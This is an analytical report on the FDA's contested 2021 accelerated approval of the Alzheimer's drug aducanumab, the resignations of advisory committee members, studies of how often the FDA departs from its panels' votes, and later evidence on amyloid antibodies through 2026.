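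Documents that came out later only partly support Knopman. The Office of Neuroscience seems to have been committed to approval by November 2020, but the policy council resisted the following spring, which makes it hard to call the outcome foreordained for the agency as a whole. Knopman had seen none of these records when he resigned, and he qualified his claim with the word "appears".

Kesselheim also thought the decision was scientifically wrong, and called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". On the day of the approval, he had argued more specifically on Twitter that accelerated approval "is not supposed to be the backup" for trial data too weak for regular approval (quoted in WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer's drug approval*). The statute contains no such rule, but the FDA's guidance encourages companies to raise the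 accelerated route early in a drug's development, and Peter Stein had conceded that this use was not typical.

Perlmutter said that approving a drug that may not work could "impair future research into new treatments". Diana Zuckerman had made a similar argument at the public hearing.

Only Kesselheim complained of a repeated pattern. He had voted against eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug that the FDA approved in 2016 after the same committee had advised against it, and he concluded that the agency was not "presently capable of adequately integrating" the committee's recommendations into its decisions. Perlmutter was also on the committee then, but Fierce Biotech's *AdComm member quits over FDA approval of Biogen's Aduhelm* notes that he missed the eteplirsen meeting. Two cases in five years would understandably bother someone who had voted in both, but they are too few to show how the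 FDA treats its committees in general.

### The members who stayed

Some of the sharpest criticism came from members who did not resign. In June a committee member who had once chaired the panel wrote a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* with an investigator from the aducanumab trials. According to Medical Xpress' *FDA advisory panelist outlines issues with aducanumab's approval for Alzheimer's disease* (2021), they worried mostly about what would happen in clinics. Doctors would in effect be treating an amyloid level, insurers would have to decide whom to cover with little evidence to guide them, and patients might owe up to 20% of the cost of a drug that might not help them.

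The fullest statement came on 28 July in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where Alexander, Knopman and colleagues (2021) argued in *Revisiting FDA Approval of Aducanumab* that the FDA had no good basis for using amyloid as a surrogate. The seven authors included all three members who had resigned and three who had not: Caleb Alexander, the statistician Richard Kryscio and Bruce Ovbiagele, a neurologist at the University of California, San Francisco. The seventh, Scott Emerson, had been a temporary member for the November meeting. Endpoints News' *Alzheimer's adcomm members question FDA* reported that all seven had voted against the drug, but Knopman had sat out the meeting and Ovbiagele was not on its roster. The committee's chair, Fountain, and the other two remaining members, Michelle Mielke and Dawndra Jones, did not sign.

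The seven authors made a scientific argument and a procedural one, and SharpBrains' *Alzheimer's & Dementia researchers challenge FDA's approval of Aduhelm* (2021) extracts the core of both. Their scientific argument was that a surrogate "should strongly correlate with a clinical end point", and that the FDA's own statistical review had found no such correlation in Studies 301 and 302. They also pointed out that more than two dozen therapies based on the amyloid hypothesis had failed to produce a meaningful benefit.

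Neither scientific point is decisive. A strong correlation is a stricter test than the statute's "reasonably likely to predict", and the FDA reasonably answered that the earlier antibodies that failed had cleared little plaque. The FDA's 2018 draft guidance on early Alzheimer's disease is also slightly less awkward for the agency than it appears. Its sentence about unreliable biomarkers concerned people who did not yet have symptoms, as the House Energy and Commerce and Oversight Committees (2021) noted in a 1 September letter to Woodcock. The aducanumab trials had enrolled people who already had symptoms.

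The procedural argument was stronger. Alexander and colleagues wrote that the reviews released in June did not "justify the failure to seek advisory-committee input on this important question". They called the approval a "regulatory failure" and wanted a prompt investigation. Another panelist told Pink Sheet that the "billion-dollar question" was why the FDA had given so little information to justify the surrogate. The experts and the FDA disagreed about that justification, so a public meeting would have been the obvious place to argue it.

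### How the FDA defended itself

On 7 June, before anyone had resigned, Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug center, published a statement titled *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*. She conceded that the data were "highly complex" and left "residual uncertainties regarding clinical benefit". She said the agency had followed its "usual course of action" for difficult data by examining the trials closely, asking the committee for input and listening to patients. It had concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, she said, and it could take steps to remove the drug if the confirmatory trial failed. She thanked the committee and acknowledged that it had rejected Study 302 as the primary evidence. She also wrote that accelerated approval "was not discussed by the Advisory Committee", but did not say why.

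She overstated the evidence when she wrote that the aducanumab trials were the first to show that reducing plaque "is expected to lead to a reduction in clinical decline". The trials showed that the drug reduced plaque. The FDA itself expected that this would reduce clinical decline, and the committee members and the agency's statisticians doubted it.

At a press briefing the same day, Stein said that FDA experts had looked at trials of seven drugs aimed at amyloid and found "a strong relationship" between plaque removal and clinical benefit. Cavazzoni denied that Biogen had improperly influenced the decision (Thompson, 2021, *FDA defends approval of controversial Alzheimer's drug*). She said frequent contact with a company was essential for understanding a complicated data set. This is a fair defense of talking to Biogen, but not of writing the committee's briefing document with the company.

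The FDA said little about the resignations. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg News that the agency did not comment on individual members, and that it had considered the committee's input, the overall evidence and the "dire situation" of patients. Cavazzoni responded to Kesselheim's "worst drug approval decision" remark in an interview with STAT on 22 June, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project. "We strongly disagree with that characterization," she said, calling the data and the rationale "very solid ground".

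Woodcock described the evidence in similar terms. In mid-June she told BioCentury that she had not been personally involved in the decision. Endpoints News' *Woodcock defends Biogen's new Alzheimer's drug, says it has more supportive data* reported her view that aducanumab had more support than many earlier accelerated approvals, though she did not say which ones. She acknowledged "process problems" but, as Endpoints News pointed out, did not mention that the FDA had never asked the committee about accelerated approval.

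The committee's members had complained of hearing too little about the FDA's internal disagreements. Woodcock saw nearly the opposite problem, suggesting that airing those disagreements might have influenced the members, according to Pink Sheet. She conceded a bit more in July, when she said at a STAT event that the agency could possibly have handled the process "in a way that would have decreased the amount of controversy". Her concession was about the controversy, and it left open whether better consultation might have produced a different decision.

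Dunn and colleagues published the agency's most substantial defense in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 13 July, arguing that the drug's effect on plaque could be used to predict a benefit to patients. They stressed that the legal standard is "reasonably likely to predict" a benefit, not "certain to provide benefit". They also cited modeling in which patients with more exposure to the drug did better on three clinical measures in both large trials, including the failed one. The modeling is some evidence for the drug, but it has the same weaknesses as the FDA's earlier post hoc comparisons by dose.

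The FDA officials wrote that they first concluded the trials fell short and only then, facing "a challenge", turned to accelerated approval. This more or less matched Kesselheim's description of it as a backup, but they defended its use as proper, arguing that Congress had created the route for this kind of uncertainty. They did not explain why they had not consulted the committee again.

Kesselheim replied in the same journal that week, in an article led by Bishal Gyawali of Queen's University in Ontario. They objected to the nine years the FDA had given Biogen for its confirmatory trial, when the median for cancer drugs on the accelerated route was 3.4 years, according to Craven (2021), in *FDA defends Aduhelm's accelerated approval, while others call for reform*. They wanted the FDA to withdraw a drug's approved use automatically if the confirmatory trial failed. The nine-year timetable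 weakened Cavazzoni's assurance that the FDA could remove the drug.

FDA officials also answered the seven experts in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *An Appropriate Use of Accelerated Approval*, Dunn, Stein and colleagues (2021) wrote that the benefit was "supported by two controlled trials". Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatric drugs, quoted the passage in *Researchers Debate the FDA's Controversial Alzheimer's Drug Approval* and took it to mean the two large trials. The officials more likely meant Study 302 and the small Study 103, which the FDA had cited together before.

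### The narrowed label and the call for an investigation

On 8 July the FDA changed the drug's label, advising doctors to start treatment in patients with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, as in the trials, and noting that there were no safety or effectiveness data for other stages. The House Energy and Commerce and Oversight Committees pointed out that the formal indication was still "for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease". They estimated that about 1.5 million Americans were at the early stages, compared with more than six million with the disease overall, so the new advice mattered for practice.

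Woodcock later said that the Office of Neuroscience was following its established policy of writing broad labels for neurodegenerative diseases. Pink Sheet's *And Then There Were Three* counted this as the third explanation for the original label, and reported that the FDA declined to answer follow-up questions about the policy.

The day after the label change, Woodcock asked the independent inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, to investigate contacts between Biogen and FDA staff, including some that may have taken place outside formal channels. She asked only whether those contacts had broken the agency's policies. She also said she had "tremendous confidence" in the staff, according to BioPharma Dive.

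The request did not cover how the committee had been treated or the choice of amyloid as a surrogate. Kesselheim told Oakes (2021), in *Woodcock calls for investigation into Aduhelm approval*, that he wanted an independent, public review of the entire decision, going back to the futility analysis of March 2019. BioCentury's *Woodcock acts to bolster confidence in FDA, distance herself from Aduhelm controversy* (2021) suggested that Woodcock had a political motive, since the affair threatened her chances of becoming permanent commissioner and an inquiry into contacts with Biogen could direct attention to staff rather than leaders. That may be so, but she was also exposing her own agency to an investigator with subpoena powers.

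On 4 August the inspector general announced a broader review than Woodcock had requested, including how the FDA decides when to use accelerated approval and how it handles scientific disputes. According to RAPS, the review would not "assess the scientific appropriateness" of the approval, so it could not settle Kesselheim's main objection.

### Whether resigning achieved more than staying

The resignations drew attention in Congress. In their 1 September letter, the House committees quoted Kesselheim's "worst drug approval decision" and Knopman's "sham process". They asked Woodcock whether the FDA had considered putting accelerated approval to the advisory committee, who had decided against it and why, and how the agency had chosen the November voting questions. The committees, which had the power to demand documents, were taking up complaints that Perlmutter and Kesselheim had made.

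It is much harder to show that the resignations caused the investigations. The House chairs had announced their investigation before Woodcock wrote to the inspector general, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairs Maloney and Pallone Issue Statement on FDA Request* (2021). By then lawmakers were also angry about the $56,000 annual price, and STAT had reported an undisclosed meeting between Dunn and a Biogen executive, the kind of contact Woodcock's letter was about. The label change dealt with a separate criticism that even some supporters of the drug had made. The FDA did not reverse the approval that summer.

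Staying on the committee had not worked especially well either. Kesselheim had voted against eteplirsen, criticized its approval in *JAMA* and remained on the committee for almost five more years, and the FDA still approved another drug against the committee's advice. The article he published with Alexander and Emerson in March 2021 had not stopped the aducanumab approval. These are only two cases, but they make it hard to argue that the three members who resigned should have stayed and tried to persuade the FDA from inside.

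However, members did not have to resign to speak out. Alexander, Kryscio and Ovbiagele signed the same article as the members who resigned, called for the same investigation and kept their votes. The House committees cited the article repeatedly for its argument about amyloid, and cited the resignations mainly to show how strongly experts objected. Four senior FDA officials signed a reply to the article, while the resignations drew a short statement from a spokeswoman and Cavazzoni's remark to STAT. The two effects are hard to separate, because three of the article's seven authors had resigned and news reports on the article mentioned it. Still, most of the visible effect seems to have come from published criticism rather than the resignations.

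## How often the FDA departs from its panels' votes

Several teams have found that the FDA acts in line with roughly four in five of its panels' votes, so Kesselheim's complaint that it cannot make proper use of its committee's advice looks too strong as a general description of the agency. But panels mostly vote yes and the FDA mostly agrees with them, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what happens after a no vote. When a panel votes against a new drug, the FDA approves it within a year about one time in eight, and eventually about one time in three.

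### Counts from 2001 to 2025

Public Citizen's *Suboptimum Use of FDA Drug Advisory Committees* (2006) found a disagreement rate of 28%, the oldest figure still in use. It is based on 71 votes held between 2001 and 2004, 20 of which the FDA decided against within the next 12 months. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 19% to 40%. Daval and colleagues cite the figure as covering 1997 to 2006, but that was the span of Public Citizen's whole database of meetings. The FDA was no more likely to override favorable votes than unfavorable ones.

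*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined a much larger sample, 376 voting meetings on drugs and devices from 2008 to 2015. According to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019), 271 of these were about new products, 78 about new uses for existing products and 27 about safety measures such as a new warning or a withdrawal. The researchers picked one yes-or-no question from each meeting and checked whether the FDA had followed the majority's vote within a year. The FDA had not done so in 83 cases, or 22%.

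In 62 of the 83 disagreements, about three-quarters, the FDA was stricter than the panel. In 48 of those 62 cases, it refused to approve a new product that the panel had backed, though it later approved 29 of these products. Zhang and colleagues, quoted in BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* (2019), argued that the agency, unlike a panel, can ask a company for another study and wait for the results.

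The FDA was more lenient than the panel in the other 21 cases. In 12 of them, the panel had wanted a safety measure that the FDA did not adopt within the year. The other nine were approvals, eight of new products and one of a new use. Zhang told BioWorld that the agency tended not to take new actions of any kind, possibly to protect its credibility. That tendency would fit both the slow approvals and the missing warnings.

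Daval and colleagues studied 409 panel meetings on drugs from 2010 to 2021, of which 298 produced a vote they could compare with the FDA's later action. They followed every product until 30 November 2022, so the agency had almost 13 years to act on the earliest votes and about one year on the latest. The FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes (88%), and the rates were nearly identical for new drugs, new uses and safety measures.

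*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the FDA acted in agreement with its panels within 12 months of 75 of 88 drug meetings, or 85.2%. The study focused on temporary members, who made up half of all voters. In seven meetings, a majority of the permanent members, but not of the temporary ones, opposed an approval that the FDA then granted. The reverse happened once. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to examine how the agency picks its temporary members.

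The consultancy 3D Communications, which companies hire to prepare them for these meetings, counted 133 meetings on drugs, biologics and devices from 2017 through 2022. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports the firm's findings that the FDA agreed with the panel 86% of the time, rejected 12 products that panels had supported and approved six that panels had opposed. The firm has no obvious reason to distort these numbers, though its clients would presumably like to know that the FDA sometimes approves a product after a negative vote.

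| Count | Votes compared | Period of votes | Time allowed for the FDA to act | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | 71 | 2001–2004 | 12 months | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 376 | 2008–2015 | 12 months | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 298 | 2010–2021 | Until November 2022 | 88% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 88 | 2017–2021 | 12 months | 85% |
| 3D Communications, in Pink Sheet | 133 | 2017–2022 | First decision only | 86% |

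Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found that the FDA went against three of seven panel votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes between 2020 and 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Two of the three decisions were approvals after negative votes. If the underlying rate were still 16%, three or more disagreements in seven votes would occur about 9% of the time, so the increase may be a real change or may be due to chance.

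### Why the figures differ

Part of the gap between 78% and 88% comes from the years covered. Almost half of the stricter decisions in Zhang and colleagues' sample fell in 2008 and 2009, and fewer than a tenth fell in the last two years, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. Daval and colleagues started in 2010, so they missed the years when the FDA most often refused products that its panels liked.

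Safety votes account for some of the remaining difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement in 13 of 27 safety meetings, and Daval and colleagues in only three of 26. The most likely reason is the deadline, since a warning that the FDA adds after 18 months counts as a disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' study and as an agreement in Daval and colleagues'. Without the safety meetings, Zhang and colleagues' disagreement rate would be 20%.

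Chaudhry and colleagues counted three tied votes as disagreements regardless of the FDA's decision, which lowered their agreement rate. If they had dropped the ties, as Daval and colleagues did, the rate would have been 75 out of 85, or 88%, the same as in the larger study. The match doesn't independently confirm that figure, because the two studies and the 3D Communications count cover many of the same meetings.

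Researchers also have to decide what counts as a negative vote. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, describes an earlier paper by Daval's team that listed ten new drugs the FDA had approved after negative votes between 2010 and 2021. One was flibanserin, a treatment for low sexual desire in women. The 2023 study describes flibanserin's panel as voting no at first and yes at a second meeting.

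Aducanumab is hard to classify. Daval's team counted it as a negative vote, although the FDA never asked the panel whether to approve the drug. Chaudhry and colleagues seem to have left it out. They excluded four meetings that did not use yes-or-no questions, and the November committee could also vote "Uncertain". They also recorded no meeting at which both the permanent and the temporary members opposed a drug that the FDA went on to approve.

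### The chance of approval after a negative vote

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the FDA was more lenient than the panel in 21 of 376 cases, or 5.6%. This understates how often the FDA is more lenient after an unfavorable vote, because most of the 376 votes were favorable, and a favorable vote cannot lead to this kind of disagreement. The FDA was more lenient after 19% of the unfavorable votes, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), which implies that there were about 110 unfavorable votes.

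The FDA approved the product within a year after about one in ten panel votes against approval. This rate is lower than 19% because 12 of the 21 cases behind that figure were about safety measures, which leaves nine approvals. Between 12 and 26 of the unfavorable votes must also have been about safety, so panels voted against approval roughly 85 to 100 times.

Daval and colleagues give the numbers for new drugs directly.

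| Panel's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The last column has smaller totals because it excludes eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced. These rates are rough because there are so few cases. After a negative vote, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22% within a year, and from 23% to 46% in the longer run.

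The FDA approved aducanumab seven months after the vote, so 12% is the better comparison. Many of the later approvals came years after the vote, when companies may have had new evidence. The median time from vote to approval was more than 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. Daval and colleagues acknowledge that it would be unfair to say the FDA overruled its experts in all 20 approvals that followed a negative vote.

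They do criticize the agency for seldom asking a panel to vote again. Only eight of the 325 meetings with a regulatory vote revisited a question that a panel had already voted on. Six of the eight were about drugs that had lost their first vote. All six won the second, and the FDA approved them. Together with the 20 drugs in the table, that makes 26 that reached the market after an initial no vote, and the FDA held a second vote on fewer than a quarter of them. The agency probably reconvened panels when the evidence had clearly improved, which would explain why all six drugs won their second vote. For the other 20 drugs, no panel voted on whether any new evidence answered the original objections.

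*FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) quotes a commentary by Genevieve Kanter. She took the gap between the FDA's 97% agreement with positive votes and its 67% agreement with negative ones as a sign that the agency "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs". This seems to read too much into the final column of the table. A rejected drug can return with better data and win approval, while an approved drug is still counted as approved, so agreement with positive votes can only rise over the years and agreement with negative votes can only fall. After one year, the FDA had followed 85% of the positive votes and 88% of the negative ones, which doesn't indicate a lean toward approval.

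The FDA may be more likely to approve a drug after a negative vote if the drug has a priority review, which the agency reserves for potentially significant improvements in treatment. Aducanumab had a priority review. In the 3D Communications figures in Pink Sheet, 17% of priority applications had a negative vote followed by a rejection and 4% had a negative vote followed by an approval, so the chance of approval after a negative vote was about 19%. For standard reviews the shares were 44% and 4%, or a chance of about 8%. These rates rest on six approvals, and one more or one fewer would change them a lot.

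### Where aducanumab fits

Aducanumab's approval was the rarer kind of disagreement, in which the FDA approves a new product that its panel opposed. Zhang and colleagues found eight such approvals in eight years, and 3D Communications found six in six years. Of five decisions involving the nervous system committee between 2017 and 2022, aducanumab's approval was the only one in which the FDA went against the committee.

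The margin of the vote makes the aducanumab approval more unusual. Zhang and colleagues tested several possible explanations for disagreement, including conflicts of interest on the panel, media coverage and how favorable the public speakers were, but found that the type of decision and how united the panel was mattered. The FDA was much more likely to depart from a split vote. (Public Citizen had found no such pattern, but the 71 votes it studied may have been too few to reveal one.) The November committee was far from split, with nobody on Biogen's side in its final vote. The FDA has departed from other lopsided votes, though. In 2014 its cancer committee voted 11 to 2 to put off a decision on olaparib, an ovarian cancer drug, and the agency approved it that December, though for patients at a later stage of treatment than those the committee had considered.

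These counts cannot capture aducanumab's most distinctive feature, the change of legal basis after the vote, because the researchers coded each vote as for or against a product and each decision as matching or not. The lack of a direct vote on approval was less unusual, as Carome (2022) notes in *FDA Increasingly Reluctant to Seek Input From External Experts* that some other panels between 2010 and 2021 had no such vote either.

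The FDA rarely explains in detail why it rejects a negative vote, according to Daval's team, but its aducanumab review contained a section of "response and rebuttal" that addressed the November committee's objections. The team suggested using this as a model for future cases. But the committee had no chance to answer the rebuttal before the FDA approved the drug.

### Eteplirsen and other approvals after a negative vote

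Eteplirsen is the closest precedent. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease of boys, and the same nervous system committee reviewed it in April 2016. BioWorld reported that the committee voted 7 to 3 against full approval, with three abstentions, and 8 to 5 against accelerated approval. One member said afterwards that he had meant to vote for accelerated approval, which would have made that vote 7 to 6 against.

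The FDA granted eteplirsen accelerated approval that September because the drug slightly raised levels of dystrophin, the muscle protein that these patients lack. Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug center, overruled her own scientific reviewers and had cited a concern that rejection could threaten the manufacturer's finances, according to Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. Woodcock was acting commissioner when the FDA approved aducanumab almost five years later. By then, the trial meant to confirm eteplirsen's benefit had still not reported results.

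The eteplirsen and aducanumab cases both involved a grave disease, a contested surrogate endpoint, organized patients and a split inside the agency. But in 2016 the FDA asked the committee to vote on both legal routes to approval, which it did not do in 2020, and then approved eteplirsen by a route the committee had narrowly voted against. Because this committee had voted on a surrogate four years before it reviewed aducanumab, the agency could not have thought such questions were unsuitable for it. The FDA overruled its experts more openly on eteplirsen, which is in some ways less troubling because everyone knew what the experts thought.

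The dispute over selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, was mostly about timing. In 2019 the cancer committee voted 8 to 5 to wait for the results of a larger, ongoing trial. The FDA granted accelerated approval that July anyway. MedCity News reports that the agency relied on the earlier trial and on confidential early data from the larger one, supplied by its independent monitors. A committee member objected that the FDA should have waited until the data were public. The larger trial succeeded the following year, and the FDA widened the approval.

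When the FDA approved selinexor, it had data from a new trial of the drug that the panel had not seen, a justification it mostly lacked for aducanumab. Those data were confidential, however, so neither the panel nor anyone else outside the agency can check whether they justified the decision.

GSK withdrew Blenrep, another myeloma drug, in 2022 after a confirmatory trial failed. In July 2025 the cancer committee considered two combinations of Blenrep with other drugs and voted that the risks outweighed the benefits, by 5 to 3 for one and 7 to 1 for the other, according to BioSpace's *GSK's Blenrep Loses Adcomm Vote, Further Clouding Comeback Bid*. Members worried about toxicity and thought that GSK had not found the right dose. In October the FDA (2025) approved the combination that had lost 5 to 3, but only for patients who had already had at least two other treatments. Jefferies counted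 this as going against the panel, and it was, but the panel's advice may have helped to narrow the approval.

The other drug the FDA approved against a panel's advice in 2025 was Zusduri, for bladder cancer. Oncology Pipeline reports that the panel voted 5 to 4 against it, so one changed vote would have put the panel in favor.

### Disagreement among the FDA's own reviewers

When the FDA overrules a panel, some of its own staff often agree with the panel, as some statisticians did with the November committee. In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined the published review documents for all 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They found at least one recorded disagreement among reviewers or leaders for 42 of the drugs (24%). Most disagreements were about matters such as safety warnings, follow-up studies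 or the wording of the label. Reviewers or leaders disagreed about whether to approve the drug for only 12 of the 174 (7%).

Aducanumab would fall in that smaller group. Statisticians opposed approval in three of the recorded disputes, so their dissent in 2021 was uncommon but not unprecedented. The FDA required a follow-up study or a formal risk-management plan for 11 of the 12 contested drugs, much as it required a confirmatory trial for aducanumab. The agency seems to often settle internal disputes by approving the drug with conditions. The sample can't establish this, however, because it includes only approved drugs. Disputes that ended in rejection left no approval file to examine.

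MacGregor and colleagues could count only written disagreements, and they did not check whether panels had heard about them. They also worried that the FDA's plan to replace each discipline's separate review with one integrated review might hide future disputes. Without Tristan Massie's separate review, the November committee would have had much less information.

### What agreement rates cannot show

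A high rate of agreement does not mean that panels have much influence. Among the new-drug votes that Daval and colleagues followed to November 2022, 71% were favorable, and the FDA approved 78% of the drugs. If the votes and decisions were unrelated, they would still have matched about 62% of the time, because both were usually yes. They matched 88% of the time, so they are clearly related. But the panel and the agency read the same trial results, and the panel often has the agency's own analysis too, so they would often reach the same answer even if the FDA ignored the vote.

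Daval and colleagues list other possibilities, including that the FDA arranges meetings to favor the decision it already wants. The briefing document and voting questions for aducanumab were slanted toward approval in this way. If the panel had voted in favor, the case would have been counted as an agreement, just like one in which a panel had persuaded the agency.

Forrest and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of what influences FDA approvals besides the clinical evidence. Among these, only Lavertu and Weimer (2011) tried to estimate the effect of panel votes instead of just counting how often the FDA agreed with them. They found that a larger share of yes votes made approval more likely and faster, after adjusting for other factors. Such adjustment can't fully separate the panel's influence from the strength of the evidence for the drug. Forrest and colleagues add that some of the observed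 agreement may be an artifact, because the FDA chooses which drugs go to a panel and now sends far fewer. Keeping its most contentious decisions away from panels would raise the agency's rate of agreement with them.

A yes-or-no vote also leaves out some of what members thought, though perhaps not much. In *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025) read the explanations that cancer committee members gave for 990 votes between 2008 and 2022. Members described the choice as difficult in 92 votes (9.3%), most often because a post hoc analysis was unconvincing, which was also the November committee's complaint. Members struggled more when the FDA asked whether a drug's benefits outweighed its risks than when it asked the similar question of whether to approve the drug. One member thought a drug worked and deserved approval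 but hesitated over how to answer the question as the FDA had worded it.

The counts also don show whether the panel or the FDA was right. Selinexor's larger trial succeeded, which suggests that patients gained from the early approval. That doesn't prove the panel wrong, because it had advised waiting for that trial, and waiting can be sensible even if the trial later succeeds. A fair test would follow every drug that a panel voted on, including those the FDA rejected, until a good trial established whether it worked. But companies often abandon rejected drugs, so many never get such a trial.

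## Later evidence and later panels, 2021 to December 2026

Biogen discontinued aducanumab in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial before it could produce a result. Since 2021, two similar antibodies have slowed mental decline slightly in large trials, so the FDA's reliance on plaque now seems more justified. Those trials don't establish whether aducanumab itself works, and they provide little evidence about whether the FDA was right not to ask its committee about plaque. The agency's later dealings with its panels, including three contentious meetings in July 2026, are better evidence on the second question.

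### Whether aducanumab works

Biogen started the confirmatory trial, called ENVISION, in 2022 and planned to enroll about 1,500 people. In January 2024 it announced that it was ending the trial and abandoning the drug. It said the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness and that it wanted to spend the money on lecanemab, among other things. Aducanumab had hardly sold. European regulators had refused to approve it in December 2021, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage of plaque-removing antibodies with accelerated approval to patients in clinical trials.

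In 2021 Patrizia Cavazzoni had reassured critics that the FDA could remove the drug if its confirmatory trial failed. That safeguard works only if the company finishes the trial, and a company has little reason to finish a trial of a drug that isn't selling. Patients who took aducanumab outside trials risked brain swelling and bleeding, and their treatment added little to what is known about whether the drug helps.

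The best remaining evidence for aducanumab is indirect and comes from lecanemab, which acts in much the same way. Study 302 found that aducanumab had a benefit of 0.39 points on the CDR-SB, and lecanemab later showed a benefit of 0.45 points in a trial that ran to completion. This makes Study 302 more believable than it was in 2020, and a small benefit from aducanumab now seems more likely than not. But the failure of Study 301 still counts against the drug, and evidence about lecanemab can't show that aducanumab's benefit was worth its higher rate of side effects.

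### Whether removing plaque predicts a benefit

Since the approval, large trials of three antibodies, lecanemab, donanemab and Roche's gantenerumab, have tested the idea. The trial reports are *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck and colleagues, 2023), *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (Sims and colleagues, 2023) and *Two Phase 3 Trials of Gantenerumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Bateman and colleagues, 2023). All the trials measured plaque in centiloids, a brain-scan scale on which 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 is typical of people with mild Alzheimer's dementia.

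| Drug | Patients | Plaque removed, compared with placebo | Benefit on CDR-SB (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | 1,795 | 59 centiloids | 0.45 points (0.23 to 0.67) |
| Donanemab | 1,736 | About 86 centiloids | 0.70 points (0.45 to 0.95) |
| Gantenerumab, first trial | 985 | 66 centiloids | 0.31 points (−0.05 to 0.66) |
| Gantenerumab, second trial | 980 | 56 centiloids | 0.19 points (−0.17 to 0.55) |

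Lecanemab and donanemab both succeeded, and each produced a benefit of about 0.08 points for every 10 centiloids of plaque removed. At that rate, gantenerumab should have produced benefits of about 0.5 points. Its results were roughly half that and not statistically significant, though both trials are compatible with a true benefit of 0.5 points. It also removed plaque more slowly than the other two drugs, so its patients spent less time with low plaque levels. The gantenerumab trials are therefore weak evidence against plaque as a surrogate, considerably weaker than the evidence for it from lecanemab and donanemab.

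Pooled analyses have reached different results depending on which trials they included. In February 2021, before the FDA approved aducanumab, Ackley and colleagues published *Effect of reductions in amyloid levels on cognitive change in randomized trials*, which pooled 14 trials and found that lowering amyloid had little or no effect on cognition. It compared whole treatment groups, which avoids the problem that patients who lose a lot of plaque may differ from those who don't. Pang and colleagues (2023), a team from Biogen, used the same method on 16 trials and found a significant effect. The FDA argued in 2021 that the failures of drugs that barely reduced plaque prove little, and that argument has held up fairly well.

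How much the benefit matters to patients is still in dispute. *Clinically Important Benefits and Harms of Monoclonal Antibodies Targeting Amyloid for the Treatment of Alzheimer Disease* (Ebell et al., 2024) reviewed trials with more than 23,000 participants and found that none of the average improvements reached the usual thresholds for a change that patients would notice. But those thresholds come from changes in individual patients, and applying them to the average difference between two groups is contentious. A drug that delays decline could also produce a larger difference after three or four years than after 18 months. The harms are easier to count. Scans showed brain swelling in about 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% on donanemab, compared with about 2% on placebo in each trial.

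### What happened when the FDA asked directly

The FDA handled the committee differently for these two drugs. It gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 based on plaque removal, again without convening a panel. But the company had already finished its large trial, and in June the agency asked the Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee whether that trial verified the drug's clinical benefit. All six voting members said yes, and the FDA granted traditional approval in July. In June 2024 the same committee voted on whether donanemab was effective in the patients its trial had enrolled and whether its benefits outweighed its risks. The vote was 11 to 0 in favor on both questions, and the FDA approved the drug the next month.

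These votes suggest that the committee did not turn down aducanumab out of hostility to amyloid drugs. They do not prove it, because the membership had changed a good deal since 2020, but a committee with the same remit accepted the same kind of drug once a trial clearly supported it. The members in 2020 were also judging Study 302, not amyloid drugs in general, so the success of two other drugs does not make that judgment wrong.

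The prediction FDA leaders made about plaque in 2021 now looks roughly right for the class of drugs. Whether they should have put it to a public committee first depends on what they knew then. A committee might have advised them to wait for the lecanemab results, which arrived in September 2022, 15 months after the approval. Waiting would have delayed access to a drug that very few patients ended up taking.

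### AMX0035, a drug whose panel voted twice

In 2022 the FDA went back to the advisory committee about AMX0035, Amylyx's ALS drug, as Perlmutter and Kesselheim had wanted it to do with aducanumab. ALS destroys the nerves that control movement and usually kills within a few years.

Amylyx had one trial with 137 patients. *Trial of Sodium Phenylbutyrate–Taurursodiol for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Paganoni et al., 2020) reported that patients on the drug lost 1.24 points a month on a 48-point scale of daily functioning, compared with 1.66 on placebo (p = 0.03). A follow-up in which everyone could take the drug suggested that those who started earlier lived longer. In March 2022 the FDA's advisory committee voted 6 to 4 that these data did not establish that the drug worked.

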